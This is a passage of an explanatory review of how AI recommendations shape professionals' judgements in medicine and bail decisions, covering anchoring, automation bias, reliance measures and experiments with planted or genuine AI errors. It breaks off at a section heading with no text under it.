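# How AI recommendations affect professionals' decisions, the options they consider and anchoring in high-stakes work

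## What a recommendation can do to a judgement, and how it is measured

Many professionals now see an AI system's output when they make decisions. Software marks a suspicious patch on a breast scan before the radiologist gives an opinion. A child-protection worker who takes a call about a family may see a risk score, a number that summarises the predicted probability of a bad outcome. Judges see similar scores at bail hearings, and military staff see lists of possible targets. Each of these outputs is a recommendation, meaning that it names or ranks a diagnosis, an action or a level of risk for the person who must decide.

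Research on AI advice builds on two older fields. Psychologists studied how people revise an estimate after hearing someone else's, and aviation researchers studied how pilots' attention changes when a computer monitors the instruments for them. Studies of AI advice then surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). They test whether people decide better with a recommendation than without it, which an accurate system does not guarantee. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) says the assumption that a model's accuracy transfers to the clinician using it is seldom examined.

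### Where advice enters a decision

A doctor in an emergency department sees a patient with sudden chest pain. She asks about the pain, examines him, and orders a heart tracing and blood tests. She uses the findings to form an option set, the diagnoses she is willing to consider: a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the wall of the aorta, perhaps a strained muscle. (Doctors call the written version of this list a differential diagnosis.) She weighs each diagnosis against the findings, then chooses one and a treatment. Now suppose software on her screen displays "heart attack" as the most likely diagnosis.

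If the suggestion appears while she is still gathering information, it may steer what she looks for. For example, she might ask about heart disease in the family and not compare the blood pressure in his two arms, a check that could point to a torn aorta. If it appears while she is forming options, it may add a diagnosis that she would have forgotten, or it may end her search for others. Working memory holds about four chunks of information, as Sánchez notes, which limits how many competing diagnoses a clinician can weigh under time pressure, so a good reminder is valuable. When she weighs the options, an ambiguous tracing may look more like a heart attack once she has read the suggestion. When she chooses, she may drop her own diagnosis because departing from the software's suggestion, known as an override, would be hard to defend if things went badly. The choice matters here because the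 blood thinners that doctors give for a heart attack can be dangerous to a patient with a torn aorta.

A blood analyser has a much narrower effect on a doctor's judgement than an AI system, because it supplies a reading and leaves the interpretation to the doctor, while the AI system supplies the interpretation too. Sánchez describes two ways clinicians can use that interpretation. In calibrated reliance, the clinician thinks of possible diagnoses first, then weighs the system's answer alongside the other findings and looks into any conflict between them. In uncalibrated reliance, the clinician starts from the system's answer and defers to it when there is a disagreement. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale, not as two types of clinician.

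### Anchoring, automation bias and premature closure

The idea of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They showed people a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people starting from an initial value and adjusting too little. They described such rules of thumb as economical and usually effective, though liable to predictable errors.

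Anchoring, in the broad sense used here, is a pull on a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand, whether or not it deserves that influence. The anchor may be arbitrary, such as a number from a wheel of fortune shown before a question about the United Nations, or informative, as a diagnostic system's recommendation about a patient usually is. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler argue that telling credible advice from arbitrary anchors is a major part of taking advice rationally. They presented the same information to people either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor, which separates the effect of a trusted source from the effect of the number alone.

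Automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. It covers two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Both can occur in a single task. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a participant could miss a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared, or act on an alert that was clinically wrong.

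Measuring omission errors requires a control group, because people also miss things without a machine's help. Skitka had 80 students work through simulated flights, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and the study compared how often each group missed those six. For six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges contradicted. Participants knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid sometimes wasn't, so following the directive counted as a commission error.

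Premature closure is a medical term for settling on a diagnosis before considering the reasonable alternatives. Sánchez lists it among the characteristic errors of unassisted reasoning, and an AI recommendation gives doctors another occasion for it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a possible case in which a usually reliable system rates the risk of cancer as low for a kind of case that was missing from its training data. The busy clinician, who has learned to trust the system, stops considering alternatives. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, raises the same worry about psychologists who consult an AI system before forming their own hypotheses.

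These terms describe the process of deciding, so a doctor who closes early on "heart attack" may still be right. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe how a decision turned out. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

### How far a judgement moves

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure the pull directly. They record a person's first estimate, show the advice and record the final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

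weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then sees the AI system's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The weight given to the recommendation is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had stayed at 40% and 1 if they had adopted 60%.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the measure falls below 0 when a person moves away from the advice, rises above 1 when a person overshoots it, and is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. Researchers often set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide how strongly some people react. An alternative formula divides the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the distance still left to the advice. The result is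 always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. For example, if a pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the advice is 60%, moving to 45% gives 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25, and moving to 30% gives 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25.

The timing of the two estimates also matters. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts judge 20 images unaided, then judge them again with AI advice two weeks later. The break lets memories of the earlier answers fade. But people who estimate the same thing twice seldom give the same number, so part of the change between the sessions would have happened without any advice.

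A weight of 0.5 on the advice can be the most accurate choice, so it is not a sign of bias. Suppose that the pathologist's errors and the system's errors are independent and that neither runs systematically high or low. Let P be the variance of the pathologist's errors (their average squared size), S the variance of the system's, and w the weight on the advice. The final estimate then has error variance (1 − w)²P + w²S, which is smallest when w = P / (P + S). If the two are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. If the pathologist's variance is 3 and the system's is 1, the best weight is 0.75, which brings the variance down to 0.75, lower than either achieves alone. Under these assumptions, even a poor adviser should get some weight. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a system that learned from labels written by pathologists may share their mistakes, and averaging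 cannot cancel an error that both make.

The economist Jason Collins objects that much of the literature treats sensible reliance on AI advice as bias. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) examines an experiment whose designers told participants that a system was 85% accurate, picked practice trials that matched the claim, and then supplied advice that was right much less often. Collins argues that participants who followed the advice acted sensibly on what they had been told, and that the system's output was closer to a prior belief than to an anchor. The objection is good when experimenters mislead people about accuracy, but weaker when a professional has contrary evidence and disregards it, as in automation bias.

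Researchers can therefore detect over-reliance by comparing the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice. If the pathologist's weight averages 0.5 both when the system's figure is close to the truth and when it is far off, the pathologist is not limiting the harm from bad advice by giving it less weight.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or not

Most professional decisions are choices and not numbers, so researchers count cases instead. The basic count has four cells:

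| | The professional follows it | The professional does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| The recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

The table leaves out what the professional thought before seeing the advice. A doctor may already have made the same wrong diagnosis that the AI then recommended, in which case the advice did not change her diagnosis. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, sets out the eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, each right or wrong, and shows that researchers disagree on how to label them. The traditional view counts this doctor as over-reliant. A newer view, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, excludes her case and counts only those in which either the first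 decision or the advice was right, but not both. This isolates the effect of the advice better, but it misses any cases in which a wrong recommendation strengthened a wrong opinion that the professional would otherwise have revised.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the newer scheme to define two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person keeps that decision. If a doctor switches in 12 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps her decision in 7 of 10 cases of the second, she scores 0.6 for AI reliance and 0.7 for self-reliance. Rosbach and colleagues call the three cases in which she gave up a right answer for a wrong one negative consultations, and they use the rate of such cases to measure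 automation bias.

Simpler measures would miss most of this. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice, including those the doctor would have made without it. The switch fraction is the share of decisions she changes after seeing the advice. Our doctor switched in 15 of 30 cases. A colleague who switched in 10 of the 20 and 5 of the 10 would have the same switch fraction but no ability to tell good advice from bad.

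*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates these two traits with tools from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how people tell a signal from noise. One quantity measures how ready a person is to accept advice, whatever its quality, and the other measures how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The doctor and her colleague are about equally ready to accept advice, but only she distinguishes the correct from the incorrect.

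Researchers also disagree about what over-reliance should mean. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance case by case. They define it as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and they judge whether a person over-relies or under-relies by comparing that rate with the rate for an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. In the example, someone who could tell every case apart would follow the system in 20 of the 30 disagreements, and someone who could tell none apart would do best to follow it in all 30. Both doctors followed it in 15. By this standard they under-rely on the system, even though each followed wrong advice several times. Guo and colleagues then split the lost score into a part due to following too often or too seldom and a part due to following in the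 wrong cases. The case-by-case meaning is more common and fits the way a hospital or a court reviews a mistake, but a count of over-reliance errors cannot by itself show that people should follow a system less.

### Three scores to compare

To establish whether a recommendation was worth having, a study needs to measure how well the same or comparable professionals decide without the AI (the unaided baseline), how well the professionals decide with it, and how well the AI decides alone, with no person altering its output. Counting errors of reliance does not establish this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) builds its statistical method around these three measurements.

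A study can badly mislead readers if it omits the accuracy of the professionals alone, the AI alone, or the two together. Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right unaided and 78% with the system. The system has improved their accuracy, but if the AI alone scores 85%, the doctors' changes to its output did more harm than good. If the AI alone scores 74%, doctors and system together beat either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance. A study that compares only assisted doctors with the AI cannot show whether the advice improved anyone's decisions.

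The AI's solo score also needs careful interpretation, because in a written case a person has already asked the questions, picked out the relevant findings and put them into words. In a clinic, somebody would have to do this before the system could start.

### Vignettes and field trials

Many experiments with professionals use vignettes, written cases that stand in for a real patient or family. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can show the same case to a hundred doctors, give half of them correct advice and the rest wrong advice, and attribute any difference in their decisions to the advice. They could not deliberately give wrong advice in a working clinic. Vignettes also make it easy to record a first decision before the advice appears, which the weight of advice and the two relative measures require. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments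 they examined.

A vignette cannot show how often the problem arises in practice. Experimenters may make half the recommendations wrong, while a working system might err in one case out of twenty, and people treat a source that is usually right differently from one that often fails. Participants know that they are being studied and that no patient will suffer. They usually cannot order another test, so the experiment leaves out information-gathering. They also lack the months of use in which people learn to trust a system or ignore it. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Findings from lay people and crowd workers may not carry over to a pathologist or a judge.

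Field trials give professionals recommendations during real work. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Researchers first ran it on recorded calls to test whether it could recognise an arrest. They then ran a randomised trial in which dispatchers received its alerts during live calls, and measured whether those dispatchers acted on the alerts and found more arrests.

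Researchers often cannot tell whether a decision was right. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the arrested person would have come back to court if simply released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around part of it in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received a risk recommendation in a random selection of bail hearings. The share of arrested people wrongly made to pay bail is the share who would have behaved well on simple release, minus the share whom the judge did release and who behaved well. The trial reveals only the second share. Random assignment makes the first the same, on average, in hearings with and without the recommendation, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can therefore estimate how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate without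 knowing the rate itself. The method requires that the arrested person not know whether the judge saw a score, so that the score can affect behaviour only through the decision. Because the AI alone decided no cases in the trial, the researchers can calculate only upper and lower limits on the difference between its error rate and the judge's.

Working clinics and courts also rarely record a professional's judgement before the recommendation appears. Without that first judgement, researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice. The override rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff depart from, counts sound corrections and mistakes together.

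## What happens when the recommendation is wrong

Clinics and courts rarely record enough to show how a wrong recommendation affected a decision, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately included some wrong advice. Participants' accuracy nearly always falls when the advice is wrong, often steeply. The findings are much less consistent on how far it falls, why, and whether experience helps.

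### Errors planted in the advice

Sánchez describes the best-known experiment, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with what looked like an AI system. The researchers had chosen the system's suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

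Bad advice explains only part of the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers, because good advice also raised their accuracy when the suggestions were right. The size of each effect is unknown, since readers saw a suggestion with every mammogram and the experiment has no unaided baseline. If, for example, the inexperienced group would have rated 55% of the images correctly alone, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 25 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 35. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder, which would widen the gap further.

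*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences, reports a trial of open-ended diagnosis with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference sources. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

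Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice.

Those averages differ by 11.6 points, yet the researchers report a gap of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The larger figure is an adjusted difference from a statistical model, which estimates the gap between physicians who are alike in the characteristics it includes. With 22 people in each group, a random draw can easily leave one group a little stronger. The adjustment probably widened the gap because the group with flawed advice had characteristics that predicted slightly better scores, so the plain averages hid some of the harm. The choice between the two figures matters little, since 11.6 lies well inside the interval.

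More importantly, both figures average over all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole gap came from the three with errors, where it was about 23 points by the raw averages or 28 by the adjusted figure. The gap on those three could be smaller, because physicians who spotted one error might have distrusted the sound recommendations too and lost marks there.

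The physicians' first-choice diagnoses show a similar pattern, with an average score of 90.5% in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. The adjusted gap was 18.3 percentage points. According to MedPath, which reproduces the trial's scoring rules, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the flawed text probably lowered the scores of those who read it by more than the group averages suggest.

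The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to flawed advice, but not whether the training helped. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did measure a baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a systematically biased AI model cut clinicians' accuracy below that baseline, to 61.7%. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested warning signals on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

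Most of this evidence concerns commission errors. On omission errors, Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, but that evidence also comes from a single study.

### Errors the system made on its own

When experimenters write the wrong advice themselves, they also choose how tempting it is to follow. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by giving their 28 pathology experts a real model's output, including its errors. They trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from that collection and two others, one of which was of bowel cancer. Its detections were highly accurate on about half of the 20 images, but it made substantial errors on the rest, as real systems often do when images differ from those they were trained on.

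The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each image were tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. Experts made 560 estimates with AI advice. In 67 of these, the expert had been on the other side of 25% without AI and switched to the same side as the AI's estimate. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a correct answer wrong in the other 38. Those 38 are 7% of the 560 estimates, which is the reported automation bias rate.

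The 7% is much smaller than the mammography figures, but the two aren't directly comparable. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the expert could not have lost a correct answer to wrong advice, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The mammography figures cover only images with wrong advice. The 25% line also makes the count coarse. It leaves out an expert who moved from 55% to 80% when the truth was 50%, but might include one who moved from 26% to 24%.

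On average, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. They gave poor predictions less weight than good ones, so they had some sense of when the model was failing, but the poor predictions still influenced their estimates.

Rosbach and colleagues also gave experts a ten-second countdown on half the images. Experts overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and a wide spread in both conditions, this difference could easily be chance. The relative weight that experts placed on the advice is better evidence. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference across all 28 people. So time pressure seems to increase the influence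 of the advice a little, though a countdown is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In all these experiments, the professional had to catch the error by examining the case. Clinicians can also find out that a system is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from these outcomes.

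Two online experiments had 223 physicians in their final samples. Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development, and saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw only the label, chose whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. Recovery did not depend on the labels.

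The first experiment involved 105 physicians. Whether or not patients were labelled "highly sensitive", 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug therefore raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

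The physicians' rating of the drug for "low sensitivity" patients was almost exactly right. The label led them to overrate it for the favoured group, but the "low sensitivity" patients were the ones harmed. The average physician left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated, which lowered each one's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Treating everyone would have added six or seven recoveries.

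The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0. Physicians treated 78% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and rated the drug at 67.6 for them, compared with 37% and 47.2 for the others. Vinas and colleagues regard this as the more worrying result, since the physicians failed to notice both that the labels were wrong and that the drug did nothing. Only the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings can be attributed to the AI, because every physician saw labels and earlier research without AI had shown that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

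Vinas and colleagues caution that they told participants nothing about how the system worked or whether anyone had validated it, and physicians may have assumed that someone had. They also note that clinicians in practice know a patient's history and have more than two options, and that participants reported their own profession, although the researchers asked about it twice. They were surprised that, in the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how closely they followed its labels.

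### Does experience protect?

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right, compared with 60 points for inexperienced radiologists. The smaller drop could mean that experts resist bad advice better, or only that they read difficult images better. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing each group's accuracy without AI suggestions.

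*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 259 Swedish physicians and medical students. They classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal ear, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. Immediately afterwards, they judged the same images again in a new order, this time with probability scores supposedly from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose because most of the advice was good.

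Hedman and colleagues conclude that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Their own figures for the three images with wrong advice do not bear this out:

| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice | Points lost | Correct answers abandoned per one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 1.4 |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 16 | 1.2 |
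| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 1.1 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 0.9 |

The conclusion rests on the last column, an index that Hedman and colleagues call automation bias and consider harmful only above 1. It is in effect the number of times people abandoned a correct first answer after wrong advice, divided by the number of times they kept it. Across all participants, that was 174 divided by 148, or about 1.2. The most experienced physicians had a value of 0.9, which means they still abandoned nearly half of their correct diagnoses after wrong advice. The students abandoned a little under 60%. Experience made only a small difference, and the most experienced physicians lost as many points as anyone.

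Participants changed a correct first answer 54% of the time when the AI contradicted it, compared with 9% when the AI agreed. The 9% is a rough measure of how often they would have wavered anyway. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the three images with wrong advice were harder (41% correct without AI, against 67% for the others), and people change their minds more readily when unsure. But that alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold difference. The result for the most experienced group rests on 34 people and three images, so the ranking between groups is less certain than the overall fall.

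Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a much larger difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians. They asked 21 clinicians to decide from children's records whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. On half the cases, software underlined sentences that matched the official criteria for autism and suggested a decision. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision in none of four decisions (0%) and fully trained clinicians in four of six (67%). In one of the two cases with wrong suggestions, a sentence stating that the child had autism had been left in the record by mistake. Without the software, trainees got that case right three times out of four, and fully trained clinicians got it wrong both times. These are too few decisions to show how experience affects clinicians' responses to wrong suggestions.

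Two other results suggest that experience offers some protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the relative weight experts gave the AI's advice fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience, so it was about 0.18 lower for the most senior experts than for the most junior. But this measure counts good and bad advice alike, and a senior pathologist who discounts everything also loses the benefit of correct advice. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with about 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training had a very large protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The simulation used written descriptions instead of images, and according to the study, the effect needs to be confirmed in larger groups.

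When an AI recommendation is wrong, experienced professionals still decide correctly more often than less experienced ones. The evidence suggests this is mainly because they were already more accurate before they saw the recommendation.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the experiments bear on them unevenly.

The simplest effect of a wrong recommendation is anchoring. The pathology experiment tests this most directly because it recorded each expert's unaided estimate and the model's advice on the same scale. Experts gave the advice an average weight near one half, which could be sensible averaging, as the previous section explained. The evidence of harmful anchoring is that they still moved toward the model's estimate when it was poor.

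Another explanation is that people look for evidence that fits the recommendation. None of these experiments shows where a radiologist looked on a mammogram after reading a wrong suggestion. The drug experiments come closest to testing this explanation, because the physicians' choices about whom to treat determined what they could learn. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients, about 16 of whom recovered, and 11 "low sensitivity" patients, about 8 of whom recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but the physician saw twice as many recoveries in the first group. A physician who judged by the number of recoveries would have thought the AI's labels were right. To discover that the drug was useless, the physician also had to count recoveries among untreated patients, but the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive"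 patients untreated.

Consistent with this account, physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients, with correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. But physicians who already believed the drug worked may have prescribed it more, so the correlations don't establish whether the choices shaped the beliefs or the reverse.

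Missing feedback is a third possible explanation. A radiologist who never learns that a suggestion was wrong has no reason to stop trusting the source. But feedback does not always solve the problem. Physicians in the drug experiments received it after each of 60 decisions and kept believing the labels. They learned only that a patient had recovered, and had to work out what that implied about the AI. One recovery is almost no evidence, and they could have discovered that the labels were wrong only by comparing recovery rates over dozens of patients. Telling them directly that the system had misclassified a patient might have worked better, but Vinas and colleagues did not test this.

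Early correct advice could also lead professionals to trust later advice that is wrong. The mammography experiment seems designed to build such trust, since it began with ten correct suggestions, but all the radiologists saw those ten, so there is no comparison group. A review of AI in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect whether they accepted later ones. In the eardrum study, participants knew nothing about the system and saw no opening run of correct advice, but they still gave up more than half of their correct answers when it disagreed. Trust built within a session therefore does not seem necessary for people to accept wrong advice. Trust built over months of use may have a different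 effect, which an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot measure.

### Are the planted errors too frequent?

Critics can fairly object that no hospital would buy systems this bad. The advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms after the opening ten, in half the vignettes given to one group of physicians in Pakistan, and in 14% of the eardrum images. The drug labels carried no information. Current systems do far better on many tasks, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Collins's complaint about misleading experiments also applies here, since participants could reasonably assume that a medical AI product works about as well as such products usually do.

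Because of this objection, these results can't be used to predict how often AI will mislead professionals. In the eardrum study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on the images where it appeared. One suggestion in seven was wrong, so the average loss across all images was about 2.3 points. If the same system were wrong on one image in a hundred and people reacted the same way, the average loss would be 0.16 points. The gain from correct advice on the other images would probably be many times larger.

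People often follow a wrong recommendation when they meet one, and they could do so more often as systems improve. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it is highly reliable, and that clinicians who rarely see an error may miss the few that occur. Participants in planted-error experiments, by contrast, see mistakes every few minutes and have a chance to become suspicious. Errors also get through outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases.

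A model can also have a low average error rate but a high one in a particular place. The pathology model failed on many images because they came from collections it had not trained on, without anyone planting errors. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 on outside data, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Staff at a hospital where a model performs this poorly face error rates closer to those in the experiments than to the developer's, and they may not know it.

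The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. The physicians in Pakistan faced mistakes that a trained doctor should have caught. As systems improve, more of their remaining mistakes will probably be in cases that professionals also find hard, like the three eardrum images. A physician who follows the system in such a case has little evidence of her own that it is wrong, so more vigilance would not help her. If she overruled the system whenever she felt unsure, she would reject many correct recommendations.

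## Discounted correct advice and the net effect on accuracy

Rejecting correct advice is harder to spot than following wrong advice. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, a reviewer can see both errors in the record. If she dismisses a correct one, the reviewer may see only an ordinary missed diagnosis. Researchers can detect this loss by testing the AI alone on the same cases. A professional who has the AI's advice but scores below the AI alone has rejected more right answers than she has corrected wrong ones.

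### Two trials with GPT-4

The best-known study is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), conducted in late 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. It gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the rest had only the usual resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these answers without knowing which group they came from.

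The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers also gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, three times, and its median score was 92%.

Little of the chatbot's advantage reached the physicians' answers, although they did use it. Logs survive for 22 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, and all 22 had used the chatbot. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions mattered, because they had refined their own prompt over several rounds while the physicians had no training in writing one. If that is right, the physicians saw worse advice than the chatbot's 92% score implies, and part of the gap isn't due to under-reliance. Sánchez adds two possible explanations, that physicians anchored on their first diagnosis or dismissed correct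 suggestions that contradicted it, and points out that the trial tested none of the three. The time limit may also have contributed. The median physician finished five cases in the hour, and the scoring gave marks for every finding and next step, which favours a model that can write a full answer in seconds.

The group's next trial had a better result. It covered decisions about managing a patient's care, such as whether to biopsy a spot on the lung now or watch it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, and the journal version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, adds several checks. Ninety-two physicians each worked on up to five cases. They received the information in stages and could not change earlier answers.

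| | Usual resources only | With GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis trial (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management trial (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

The management scores look poor because the marking scheme listed every answer that an expert panel thought reasonable, and nobody gives them all. Physicians with GPT-4 scored an adjusted 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, though the interval for that difference runs from about 7 points in one direction to 9 in the other.

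Some of the gain may reflect fuller answers rather than better judgement. Graders gave marks for good answers but took none away for bad ones, so a physician could score higher by adding the chatbot's suggestions. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the gain fell to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant. They also rated how likely each answer was to harm the patient. The likelihood was medium or high for 12.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 14.3% without, and the share that could cause severe harm was almost the same in both groups.

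*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies, suggests that the two trials' results could differ because of the task, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the chatbot. The answer format is one plausible cause, since the diagnosis trial allowed only three diagnoses and three next steps, which limited the marks that extra suggestions could earn.

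### How radiologists misweigh a probability

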